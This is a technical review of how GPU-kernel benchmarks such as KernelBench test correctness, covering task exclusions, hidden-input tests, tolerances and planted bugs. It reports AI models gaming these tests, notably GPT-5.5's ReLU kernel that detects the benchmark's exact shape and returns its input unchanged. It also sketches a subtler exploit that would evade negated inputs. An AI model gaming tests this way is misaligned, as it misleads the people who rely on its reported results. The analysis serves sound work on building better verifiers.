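Sakana's own audit is the most severe. Its kernel-writing system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 in their original form. The average fell to 1.49x after the company excluded the tasks it considered compromised. Because of how Sakana chose the tasks, this drop doesn't show that more than half of the reported speedup was false.

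Sakana used five criteria to exclude tasks, four of which are numerical and follow METR's. The numerical criteria exclude a task if its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, if their standard deviation across seeds is below 0.01, if they are nearly uniform along an axis, or if changing the inputs moves them by less than 0.01. For the fifth criterion, Sakana asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the baseline was inefficient or did redundant work. In total, Sakana excluded 88 of 200 tasks, 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2. Claude's judgement was the only reason for excluding 10 of the Level 1 tasks and about 50 of the Level 2 tasks, so the numerical criteria alone would have excluded fewer than 30.

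The numerical criteria also produce false alarms. They exclude plain softmax, one of the most common operations in a language model, because its outputs for a row of 16,384 numbers average 0.00006. That is a good reason to enlarge the outputs or tighten the tolerance, but in general a kernel can't get the right answer without computing the softmax.

The language model's judgement looks even less reliable. It missed problems 23 and 80, where all of the reference's work is wasted, and only the numerical criteria caught them. But it flagged a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), which is an ordinary neural network layer. It also flagged the GELU function of task 88 in Level 1. PyTorch computes that version of GELU in seven separate steps and writes the intermediate results to slow memory each time, so a kernel that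 does everything in one pass is much faster. KernelBench-Verified presents such a kernel, with a speedup of 8.5x, as a good example of genuine optimization. Level 2 was designed to test the skill of combining steps like this, and a criterion that treats separate steps in the baseline as a defect removes the tasks where a good kernel can gain the most speed.

Excluding tasks with slow baselines lowers the average speedup even when every kernel is correct and well written. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x therefore comes from removing speedups due to constant answers, valid simplifications such as the diagonal matrix, and probably a good deal of ordinary fusion. Sakana does not report how much each contributes.

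By a rough calculation, a few tasks have a large effect on the average speedup. If 3.13x is an ordinary average over 200 tasks and includes the two kernels that Sakana prints, the speedups add up to 626, and those two account for 175 of that. Removing just those two lowers the average to about 2.28x, which is about half of the total drop. The other 86 excluded tasks would then average about 3.3x, which fusion could explain as easily as a loophole could.

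Li and colleagues' results support part of Sakana's list. Seven of their ten largest speedups are on tasks from Levels 1 and 2, and six of those seven tasks are on Sakana's list. The list is therefore good at finding tasks where very large speedups are possible, although the overlap does not show that the speedups are false. Sakana's 1.49x is best read as the average gain on tasks where PyTorch's own code has little obvious waste. The same system's best speedup for a forward pass was about 2.5x on robust-kbench, the replacement benchmark Sakana built with more realistic tasks and varied input shapes.

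## Re-scoring studies: the same kernels on different inputs

Most shortcuts work only on the inputs the test uses. They may need positive numbers, one matrix size, or values random enough to hide a mistake, so other inputs will expose them. An exception is a kernel that returns zeros on a task whose answer is always zero, because it is right on every input. To find faults that depend on the input, several groups have taken kernels that had already passed a test like KernelBench's and rerun them on new inputs. Their headline figures for hidden faults range from about 12% to more than 50%, largely because the groups disagree about which inputs a kernel has to handle.

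### Two high estimates and a controlled test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for benchmarks that test AI agents and applies it to ten of them. It concludes that KernelBench overstates the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. By that estimate, if 80% of a system's kernels pass, only 49% are correct.

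To reach this figure, they took three AI-written kernels for each Level 1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. They mainly looked for faults that KernelBench misses because it changes only the values of its inputs, not their shape or memory layout.

Layout matters because PyTorch can transpose a matrix without moving any numbers. A matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is stored in memory as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Its transpose has rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but PyTorch keeps the same memory and changes only the strides, the step sizes used to read it. A kernel that ignores the strides and reads the memory in order gets rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), so it computes with the wrong matrix.

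Some of the flaws come from the choice of input values. If every input lies between 0 and 1, relu(x − 2) always returns 0, so a kernel that writes only zeros passes. This resembles the constant-output tasks, except that an input of 3 would make this kernel fail.

The one faulty kernel Zhu and colleagues print is a layer normalization, which rescales each row by its mean and spread. They say the kernel adds up uninitialised memory if the GPU launches more threads than the row has numbers. But in the printed code, every thread writes its partial sum to its own slot, and a thread with no numbers writes zero, so the sum doesn't include uninitialised memory. The loop that follows would lose part of the total if the number of threads were not a power of two, and the fault may also lie in the launch code, which they leave out. Hand-checking was the main safeguard on the o3-mini tests, so a doubtful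 explanation in the only worked example is a reason to treat the 31% as approximate.

The larger problem is that Zhu and colleagues report one total for all their tests, without separating kernels that are wrong on the original task from those that fail only at other shapes. KernelBench requires a kernel to be correct only at the stated shapes, so the second group broke no rule. The kernels also all come from one early system, and some of its results relied on leftover memory.

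A later study used stricter checks and got a higher figure. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) ran a verifier with twelve checks on 2,638 kernels that a public system's own harness had accepted. A kernel must, for instance, return a NaN or an infinity where the reference does, give the same result on every run, work at other shapes, and sum in 32-bit precision if the reference does. The verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard test accepted, and accepted only 14 that the standard test rejected. If all 1,487 are among the 2,638, they make up 56% of them. Some of these requirements are stricter than many users would ask for. Like Wafer's repeat test, the check for identical results can reject a correct kernel whose rounding varies between runs, and many people knowingly use such kernels.

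Strict tests must themselves be checked on kernels already known to be correct or faulty. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* does this with 24 kernels built for the purpose, nine faulty and 15 correct. Its test program generates inputs with new values and new but compatible shapes. For a matrix multiplication, it picks M, K and N, then makes an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix. It compares the results with a reference computed in 64-bit precision. The test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With a sample this small, however, a test that wrongly rejects almost one correct kernel in five could still pass all 15, and one that misses more than a quarter of faulty kernels could still catch all nine.

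### Changing the values

Version 0.1 of KernelBench already offered a remedy for tests with too narrow a range of values. Stanford Scaling Intelligence added a function, `rand_mix`, that draws inputs from a pool of five distributions:

- normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
- uniform between −1 and 1;
- Laplace, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution;
- exponential, which is always positive;
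- lognormal, which is also always positive and has a long tail of large values.

Users can pick one distribution or let the function choose at random. The pool is optional, and the announcement gives the standard normal distribution as the default, but not all task files follow it. The ReLU task printed in *KernelBench-Verified*, the July 2026 study from Meta and Stanford, uses uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The difference matters for ReLU because it turns negative numbers, which make up half of a standard normal distribution, into zeros but leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged.

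In May 2026 the Meta and Stanford researchers tested seven models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro; OpenAI's GPT-5.5; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest that passed. They ran everything on an H200 data-centre GPU with a tolerance of 0.001. Their hidden tests multiply the standard inputs by the same four factors they used in their search for constant outputs.

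| Factor | Faults the test is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary errors on the original inputs |
| 3 | overflow in exponentials, rounding errors that build up in long sums |
| 0.01 | division by a very small variance, logarithms near zero |
| −1 | code that is right only for positive numbers |

The multiplication applies only to floating-point inputs and leaves zeros in place, so a triangular matrix stays triangular. A kernel must pass all four tests. Before using a test, the researchers ran the PyTorch reference on it and dropped the test if the reference returned an error, a NaN or an infinity. This removed two of the 1,000 combinations of problem and factor.

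On 29 of the 250 problems, or 11.6%, the hidden tests changed the result while the paper's other correction, a faster PyTorch baseline, had no large effect. Twenty-six of those 29 were single operations from Level 1. On another six problems, both corrections mattered. A problem counts as affected if at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the standard test and failed a hidden one, so these figures are not failure rates for kernels.

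GPT-5.5's results show how a small number of bad kernels can still distort a benchmark. After the hidden tests, it had a correct kernel among its five attempts for 99 of the 100 Level 1 problems, yet its geometric mean speedup on that level, measured against the original baseline, fell from 1.37x to 1.17x. A harness that keeps the fastest passing attempt will select a kernel that skips work over a slower, correct one until a stricter test rejects the faster kernel.

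Negating the inputs caught the most failures, for every model and at every level. When all test values are positive, the handling of negative numbers goes untested, which can hide both deliberate shortcuts and innocent mistakes. For example, a max-pooling kernel, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, might start its running maximum at 0. This works on positive inputs, but if every number in a window is negative, the kernel returns 0 instead of the largest of them. Only about 30% of the failures caught by negation also showed up when the inputs were made larger or smaller.

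Those other two tests mostly found numerical faults. GPT-5.5 wrote a group normalization kernel that calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is mathematically correct but loses precision when the spread is small compared with the mean. For example, 10,000 and 10,001 have a variance of 0.25, but their squares are about 100 million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the subtraction can't produce 0.25. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but it rose to 0.236 on inputs three times as large and to 0.089 on inputs one hundredth the size.

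For linear operations such as convolutions, these factors add little. Tripling the input triples the right answer, and if the kernel's arithmetic is linear, it also triples the kernel's error. A convolution that leaves out a small term will therefore do about equally well on all four tests. This may partly explain why the hidden tests changed so few results beyond Level 1, where convolutions and matrix multiplications take up most of the work.

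### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

The largest speedup in the study, 374x, came from GPT-5.5's answer to Level 1's problem 19. The task applies ReLU to a matrix of 4,096 × 393,216 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's code works like this:

1. It checks whether the input has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns.
2. If so, it returns the input unchanged.
3. If not, it runs an ordinary CUDA kernel that computes ReLU correctly.

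The output is exactly right on the benchmark's inputs because they contain no negative numbers. The GPU does no work, and the result arrives sooner than the GPU could have read the matrix from its memory. When the researchers negated the inputs, the code returned the negative numbers instead of all zeros, with an error of up to 1.0.

*KernelBench-Verified* treats this as deliberate reward hacking, and the code supports that reading better than most such code does. A programmer who had forgotten about negative numbers would have had no reason to include a correct ReLU for all other shapes. The model had seen the test's input function in the standard prompt, and the condition in its code matches that function's dimensions.

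Normal, uniform or Laplace inputs from version 0.1's pool would have exposed the kernel, because all three include negative numbers. The pool's exponential and lognormal inputs would have missed it, as would more random numbers from the original distribution or a tighter tolerance. If a harness picked one of the five distributions at random for each of its five trials, the chance of the kernel getting only positive numbers in every trial would be (2/5)⁵, or about 1%.

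Inputs of mixed sign can also catch an exploit that negated inputs miss. The negated matrix contains no positive numbers, so a slightly more careful exploit could check one element, return the input if that element is positive, and run the real kernel if it is negative. It would pass all four hidden tests. With normally distributed inputs, the first element is positive about half the time, and the exploit would then return a matrix containing many negative numbers. The Meta and Stanford researchers acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four fixed factors. They suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs that target its assumptions, much as Zhu and colleagues did with o3-mini.

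### Should the shapes change too?

The ReLU kernel would have passed any test that changed the input's shape, even one that also changed the values, because it runs correct code for every shape except the one the harness times. A test can detect the exploit only if it keeps that exact shape and includes negative numbers.

*KernelBench-Verified* gives this as one reason for keeping shapes fixed. The other is that good kernels depend on knowing the shape. For example, problem 92 of Level 2 ends with several operations on 64 channels, and GPT-5.5's kernel loops over exactly 64. Because the number is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If the loop's length were unknown, the compiler could do neither, and much of the gain would probably disappear. A benchmark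 that rejected such kernels would measure flexibility more than speed.

Sakana took the opposite view with robust-kbench. According to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a kernel must be correct for several input sizes, weight initialisation methods and random seeds, within a tolerance of 0.00001. For the backward pass of a linear layer, for example, the harness times the kernel with 128 input features and 10 outputs, but the configuration also lists sizes of 4,096 for each.

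Sakana then timed its best kernels on input shapes that the search had not used. The kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer with ReLU lost speed, and Sakana describes them as overfitted. A kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage. These kernels had already passed the correctness tests at several sizes, so overfitting here means lost speed rather than wrong answers. That loss matters to someone who needs one kernel for many sizes, but not to a firm that always runs the same model at the same size.

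A harness can accommodate both positions by testing unusual values at the timed shape and also running the kernel at other shapes. The correct behaviour at those other shapes depends on which ones the kernel is meant to support. The kernel for problem 92 handles fewer than 64 channels correctly, but given 128 it ignores the second half and returns a wrong answer without warning. One added line could make it stop with an error message, with almost no loss of speed. A fair test would accept either a right answer or an error message at a new shape and reject only silent errors. Specialised kernels could then keep their fixed loops, and nobody who copied one into a larger network would unknowingly get wrong results.

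### The fast kernels that survived

After both corrections, 453 kernels from five of the seven models still beat PyTorch. The Meta and Stanford researchers had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each one and judge whether it computed what the reference computes. (Both judges had also written kernels for the study.)

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither judge objected | 405 |
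| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 |
| Only Claude objected | 8 |
| Both objected | 6 |

The researchers reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged. They cleared two as ordinary shape specialisation, including the one with the 64-channel loop, and confirmed the other four (0.9% of the total) as hacks.

That figure probably undercounts the wrong kernels. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions and pass because the errors stay within the tolerance. Adding them would triple the count to 12, or 2.6%. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 objections concern edge cases. A common one is `fmaxf`, a CUDA function that returns the larger of two numbers and ignores a NaN if the other number is valid, whereas PyTorch's maximum returns the NaN. A kernel that drops NaNs can hide the first sign that a training run has failed, but none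 of the tests here include NaNs.

Two of the four upheld cases show how much care a verdict needs.

**The hinge loss.** This task, problem 100 of Level 1, takes an N × N matrix of predictions p and a list of N labels t, each +1 or −1, where N is 32,768. The reference applies one label to each column:

L = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, 1 − pᵢⱼ tⱼ)

Kimi K2.6's kernel applies one label to each row, so it uses tᵢ where the reference has tⱼ. Its reported speedup was 8.3x, and it passed every test.

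The reason is statistical. The predictions lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − pt is never negative and the maximum has no effect. The kernel's answer then differs from the reference's by

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (tⱼ − tᵢ)

If every prediction were ½, this sum would be zero, because rows and columns use the same list of labels, so only the random deviations from ½ contribute. These have a variance of 1/12, and (tⱼ − tᵢ)² averages 2. The variance of the expression is therefore N² × (1/12) × 2 / N⁴ = 1/(6N²), which gives a typical difference of about 0.4/N, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for N = 32,768. The loss is close to 1, so the tolerance allows an error of about 0.002, roughly 160 times the typical difference.

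The hidden tests were unlikely to catch this. Both inputs are floating-point numbers, so the negated test flips the sign of both the predictions and the labels, which leaves their products unchanged and repeats the original test. Multiplying both inputs by 3 raises the typical difference only to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Inputs with some structure would expose the error. Suppose the first half of the columns contains only ones and the second half only zeros, with labels of +1 and −1 respectively. The reference gives a loss of 0.5 and the kernel gives 1. A smaller matrix would also expose the error, because at N = 32 the typical difference is 0.013, more than six times the tolerance.

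The kernel is wrong and should fail, but it looks more like a mistake than a hack. Hinge loss normally has one label per example, and examples are the rows, so the kernel may compute what the task's designer intended by applying the labels to rows. The reference applies them to columns because PyTorch matches dimensions starting from the last one, and this works without an error only because the matrix is square. The wrong index also probably explains little of the speedup. PyTorch writes several intermediate matrices of about 4 gigabytes each to memory, and a kernel with the right index could avoid that too.

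**The cumulative product.** Problem 90 of Level 1 is to compute running products along each row of a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix. For the row 2, 3, 4 the answer is 2, 6, 24. GPT-5.5's kernel first fills the output with zeros. One thread per row then multiplies from left to right and stops when the running product is exactly 0. It scored 4.3x.

The kernel is correct for finite inputs. Its loop stops when the product reaches zero, and the zeros already in the rest of the output are right because the product stays zero whatever finite numbers follow. Claude, one of the two judges, objected that the kernel would leave zeros in the wrong places if the inputs were 1 or larger. This misreads the code, because with such inputs the product never reaches zero and the loop runs to the end. GPT-5.5, the other judge, identified the only real difference, which is that PyTorch returns NaN and the kernel returns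 0 if an infinity or a NaN comes after the zero.

The kernel's speed, however, comes from the test data, which are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying by one of these numbers typically shrinks the product by a factor of e, about 2.7. After roughly 104 steps, the product is too small for 32-bit arithmetic and becomes 0, so the kernel skips more than 99% of each row.

Timing the kernel on the tripled inputs could have revealed this. Numbers between 0 and 3 make the product grow by about 10% in a typical step, until it overflows to infinity after around 900 steps. The reference also returned infinities, so the researchers had dropped the test for this problem. (In discussing the kernel, they mistakenly list the tripled inputs among those whose product falls to zero.) The kernel would have passed the test anyway, because the hidden tests check only correctness and the researchers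 timed every kernel on the standard inputs. On data whose product doesn't fall to zero, each thread has to work through all 32,768 numbers in sequence, which is probably slower than PyTorch's parallel method. Timing the kernel on numbers close to 1 would show whether it is.

The task is also a poor test of correctness, because almost all of its correct outputs are zero and the others soon drop below the tolerance. A kernel that computed only the first 30 products in each row and filled the rest with zeros would almost certainly pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence had replaced a similar task, which multiplied all the numbers together, but had not replaced this one.

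The other two upheld kernels made smaller changes. Gemini 3 Flash's kernel replaces a final normalization with division by √32, which is correct as long as none of the 32 clusters is empty. None was empty in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's kernel starts a recurrent network from zeros, while the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 time steps, the difference had shrunk below the tolerance. The speedup was only 1.02x.

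For all four problems, the researchers removed the test's input function and exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels contained the old fault. Withholding the input function is a sensible precaution, since GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut depended on knowing the exact dimensions. But the result is weak evidence that withholding it prevents the faults, because the paper reports no fresh attempts with the original prompt, and models that usually write correct kernels might well have avoided the faults on a second try even with that prompt.

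## How large an error to allow: numerical analysis and planted bugs

Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel passed every test because its answer was off by about 0.00001 and the tolerance allowed an error of about 0.002. A much tighter tolerance would have caught the error but also rejected correct kernels whose rounding differs from PyTorch's. To choose a tolerance, a tester has to know how much rounding error a correct kernel produces on a given task.

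### Why correct kernels give different answers

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so near one million the available numbers are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.1 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000.125, the nearest available number, and subtracting 1,000,000 then leaves 0.125. Subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

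Each addition returns the exact sum multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is at most ε in size. For 32-bit arithmetic, ε = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose a kernel adds N positive numbers one after another. If every rounding went in the same direction, the relative error could reach about Nε. In practice sums round up about as often as down, and the errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so N errors of size ε have a total variance of Nε² and a typical total of

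√(Nε²) = ε√N

For a million numbers, the worst case is 10⁶ × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.06, and the typical error is 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00006.

*KernelBench-Verified* uses this estimate to defend its tolerance of 0.001, but with the wrong value of ε. It gives 2⁻²⁴ as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is actually 2⁻²³. This doubles the expected error from 0.00006 to 0.00012, putting it just above the stricter tolerance of 0.0001. According to the paper, several sums and functions in a row can raise the total to 0.0006. The corrected total of 0.0003 still supports rejecting 0.0001 as too strict, but it depends on a factor of five that the paper does not derive.

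A theorem by Higham and Mary, which Shi builds on, gives a firmer basis. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the chance that their total exceeds λε√N is at most about 2N × exp(−λ²/2). For a million numbers, a λ of about 7.5 brings this chance down to one in a million and gives an allowance of 0.00045.

Most GPU kernels have a much smaller error than that because they don't add a million numbers in a single chain. If 1,000 threads each add 1,000 numbers and then combine their totals in pairs, each number goes through only about 1,010 additions, and the typical error falls to about 0.000002. PyTorch's GPU sums also work in parallel.

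The estimate can also be too low. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication, cut off extra digits when they add. Shi measured this on two NVIDIA GPUs and found that the totals were always biased towards zero, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. When a sum mixes positive and negative numbers, the error can also be large relative to the answer, because it depends on the size of the numbers being added, while the answer may be close to zero. In the example with 0.1, the result was 25% too large for this reason.

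Shorter number formats make the errors larger. In bf16, ε is 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004), so a sum of 4,096 terms kept entirely in that format would have a typical error of 64ε, or 25%. Multiplications of 16-bit matrices therefore typically keep their running totals in 32 bits, according to PyTorch's documentation. A kernel that uses 16-bit totals to save time may be too inaccurate to use, even though it computes the right formula.

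### Small outputs and a 104x softmax

A loose absolute tolerance is most dangerous when the correct outputs are small. Softmax outputs over 16,384 numbers average about 0.00006, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

Whether a tighter tolerance helps depends on the inputs. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, every correct output lies between about 0.000036 and 0.000097, so an all-zero output passes even at a tolerance of 0.0001. With standard normal inputs, the largest correct output in a row is typically about 0.002, so an all-zero output passes at a tolerance of 0.01 but fails at 0.001.

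In its *Case Study* (2026), Wafer describes a softmax kernel that its agent wrote for AMD's MI300X GPU. The kernel combined a linear layer, dropout and a softmax over 16,384 values, and scored a speedup of 104.89x. One row of values filled the GPU's 65,536-byte limit on fast on-chip memory, and two small arrays for the softmax's maxima and sums needed another 256 bytes. AMD's software at the time, ROCm 6, launched the kernel anyway. According to Wafer, reads and writes to the two arrays then went to uninitialised memory, and the output was garbage but still passed at a tolerance of 0.001.

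Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel finished in 0.02 milliseconds. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 34 billion multiply-and-add steps, so finishing in that time would require 1.7 quadrillion steps per second. That is at least ten times the chip's peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic (Wafer gives a figure of 1,000 times in its post). The staff reran their existing checks by hand, and the kernel passed again. It crashed immediately on ROCm 7, which refuses requests for too much memory.

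Wafer attributes the pass to the small softmax outputs, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Where the correct value is 0.00006, any output between 0 and 0.001 passes. But Wafer also argues that softmax outputs are bounded and sum to about 1, which is true only of a correct softmax. A kernel that divides by a garbage sum could easily produce values far above 0.001.

The running time was too short for the multiplication, so the kernel may instead have stopped early or never started, leaving the output memory unchanged. If that memory held zeros, the kernel passed because the correct outputs were small enough for zeros to fall within the tolerance. If it held a leftover copy of the reference's answer, the kernel would have passed at any tolerance. Wafer published the code but not the output values, so either explanation could be right. Filling the output memory with NaN before the run would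 have settled the question.

### Requiring the same output twice

This case led Wafer to add its repeat-run check, which requires identical outputs for the same inputs and random seed. The harness already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs. The company says the check catches the faulty kernel even on ROCm 6.4.

The check uses no tolerance, so it detects differences even when the outputs are small. It also catches race conditions, in which two threads write to the same place and the result depends on which finishes last. Shah and Shrestha include a five-run version in their verifier, and 4.9% of the AI-written kernels they tested with it failed.

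A kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as one that always returns zeros, still passes a check that compares outputs from repeated runs. The harness also has to copy each output before the next run. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel, with a recorded speedup of 4.04x, that returned the same block of memory on every call. Without a copy, the harness would compare that block with itself and always find a match.

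Some correct kernels round differently from run to run, so a harness could accept differences up to the expected rounding error. Stray memory will often cause much larger differences, but it may not in a softmax with outputs near 0.00006, so the allowance would have to shrink with the outputs.

### How the tolerance changes the scores

Lower precision is usually faster, so a loose tolerance lets a model gain speed by giving up accuracy. The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* lists switching from fp32 to fp16 among the techniques behind the best kernels from a Stanford system in 2025. In fp16, ε is about 0.0005, so a kernel that makes this switch can easily pass at a tolerance of 0.01 but will often fail at 0.0001. The speedup is real, but it comes from a less accurate computation than the baseline's.

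A tight tolerance distorts the scores too, in a less obvious way. The Meta and Stanford researchers scored the same Level 1 kernels at two tolerances:

| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Correct at 0.0001 | Speedup at 0.001 | Speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90x | 1.25x |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29x | 0.57x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32x | 0.64x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46x | 0.85x |
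| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58x | 0.70x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85x | 0.85x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55x | 0.58x |

The stricter test makes GPT-5.5 look less reliable but much faster, although none of its kernels changed. The speedup is a geometric mean over only the tasks with a correct kernel. It rose from 0.90x over 99 tasks to 1.25x over 83, so the kernels for the 16 excluded tasks must have averaged about 0.16x, roughly six times slower than PyTorch.

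*KernelBench-Verified* attributes the losses to operations with large sums, such as layer normalization and softmax, whose rounding errors approach 0.0001. That is probably only part of the explanation, because being six times slower than PyTorch is more typical of hand-written convolutions and matrix multiplications, for which PyTorch calls heavily tuned libraries. PyTorch can also run these operations in TF32, a faster mode that keeps only about three decimal digits of each input. If the reference used TF32, some of the rejected kernels may have been more accurate than the reference output.

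KernelBench's own metric, fast_1, is less sensitive to this distortion, because rejecting a kernel slower than PyTorch doesn't change it.

### The one-pass variance formula

Some kernels pass because the test inputs happen to suit their arithmetic. GPT-5.5's group normalization kernel, which failed the rescaled hidden tests, calculates the variance as

E[X²] − E[X]²

This lets the kernel collect both averages in a single pass over the data. For numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, E[X²] equals μ² + σ². Rounding it causes an error of up to about ε(μ² + σ²). The subtraction then removes μ² but leaves the error, so the relative error in the variance is about

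ε(1 + μ²/σ²)

If the mean is ten times the standard deviation, the error is 0.0006% of the variance, which is harmless. At a ratio of 1,000 it is 6%, and at 4,096 the error is as large as the variance. The safe method computes the mean first and then averages the squared differences from it. Welford's algorithm achieves similar accuracy in one pass by updating the mean and the sum of squared differences with each new number.

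The formula isn't always a fault. *KernelBench-Verified* prints another GPT-5.5 kernel that uses it as an example of successful optimization. In that task, an earlier step limits every value to between −1 and 1. The mean can't be large, so the formula is safe unless the values in a group are almost equal.

Rescaling the inputs tests for this problem only indirectly, because tripling a set of numbers triples both μ and σ and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the kernel that failed, an activation function and an added bias come before the normalization, so rescaling could have changed the ratio. But the reported error of 0.236, in normalized outputs that are typically around 1, would require a ratio well above 1,000. The paper doesn't report the means or standard deviations, and the kernel may also have had another fault.

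Adding a large constant to the inputs tests the one-pass variance formula directly. In one of Shi's test sets, 1,000 is added to rows of standard normal numbers, and the formula can then get the variance wrong by several per cent. Rounding on these rows also affects correct kernels, so tolerances that Shi had tuned on more ordinary inputs rejected 30% of correct runs on this set.

### Nine planted bugs

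The nine faulty kernels in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* contain planted bugs. The paper's author, Dipankar Sarkar of Arizona State University, based the bugs on mistakes that language models make when they copy a formula into code.

Six of the bugs change the answer at almost every input size. The GELU kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5. Two normalization kernels omit a square root, and an attention kernel omits the factor that scales its scores. Another activation kernel doubles a number inside a sigmoid, and the last uses a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs instead of 0.01.

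The other three bugs appear only at certain sizes. A matrix multiplication kernel computes its sum in blocks but overwrites the running total instead of adding to it, so its result is right only when the whole sum fits in one block. Two softmax kernels mishandle the end of a row. One of them fills the unused places in its last block with 0 instead of minus infinity. Since e⁰ = 1, each unused place can add to the sum. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the kernel returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. The bug doesn't appear when a row of 256 is processed in a block of 256, because the block has no unused places.

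Sarkar's test program therefore draws sizes from lists that mix ordinary values with awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It runs 30 cases for each kernel in both fp32 and fp16, about 1,440 in total. It stores the inputs of every failure so anyone can replay it, and searches for the smallest size that still fails. The softmax kernel with the zeros failed 13 of 30 cases. It failed none of ten cases when Sarkar used only regular sizes, and six of ten when he used only awkward ones.

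A follow-up paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compared seven strategies for choosing inputs on a larger set of kernels. Awkward sizes alone had a 78% detection rate and caused no false alarms. Inputs containing NaNs and infinities raised detection to 99% but caused false alarms on 94% of correct kernels, because the testing program counted any NaN in the output as an error, even where NaN was the right answer. Shah and Shrestha avoid this by requiring NaNs and infinities to appear in the same places as in the reference's output.

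The original test made no mistakes on its 24 kernels. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention and repeated the test on five NVIDIA GPUs, from the consumer RTX 3060 to the H100. Each program got the same verdict on every GPU. This suggests the test is consistent, but the planted bugs cause errors much larger than any rounding difference between chips, and four of the 26 programs are NumPy stand-ins that don't run on a GPU. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method finds hardware-dependent faults like Wafer's memory overflow.

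The perfect score is also weak evidence because one person chose the bugs, the sizes and the tolerances, and could have made the test fit the bugs without intending to. Sarkar acknowledges that the study measures which kinds of bug a weak test lets through, not how often real models write them. For comparison, *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports that 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed ordinary tests, or 8.6%, were faulty.

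Sarkar's claim that a benchmark-style test passes all nine faulty kernels is also hard to accept. One of the kernels leaves out the 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, and no tolerance near 0.01 would allow that. Sarkar says the kernel passes because the tolerance is larger than the error, but in his later work on tolerances, the existing hand-picked ones caught it in 181 of 188 fp16 cases. The size-dependent bugs support his claim better, because a test at one convenient size can miss them however tight its tolerance is.

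### Choosing a better tolerance

A relative tolerance helps with the softmax problem because a kernel that returns zeros has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. But outputs near zero also need an absolute tolerance. In ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running trained models, tests that used only a relative tolerance kept failing. *Update tolerance of provider tests to fix flaky tests* restored a rule that combines the two, with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 for fp32, 0.0025 for fp16 and 0.02 for bf16.

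A single tolerance per format is still the same for softmax and matrix multiplication. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format. To calculate each one, Sarkar ran a correct kernel many times, recorded the largest error in each run, and multiplied the 95th percentile of these errors by 1.5. For attention in fp16, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023. On seven of the planted bugs, the share of cases detected rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, and false alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels.

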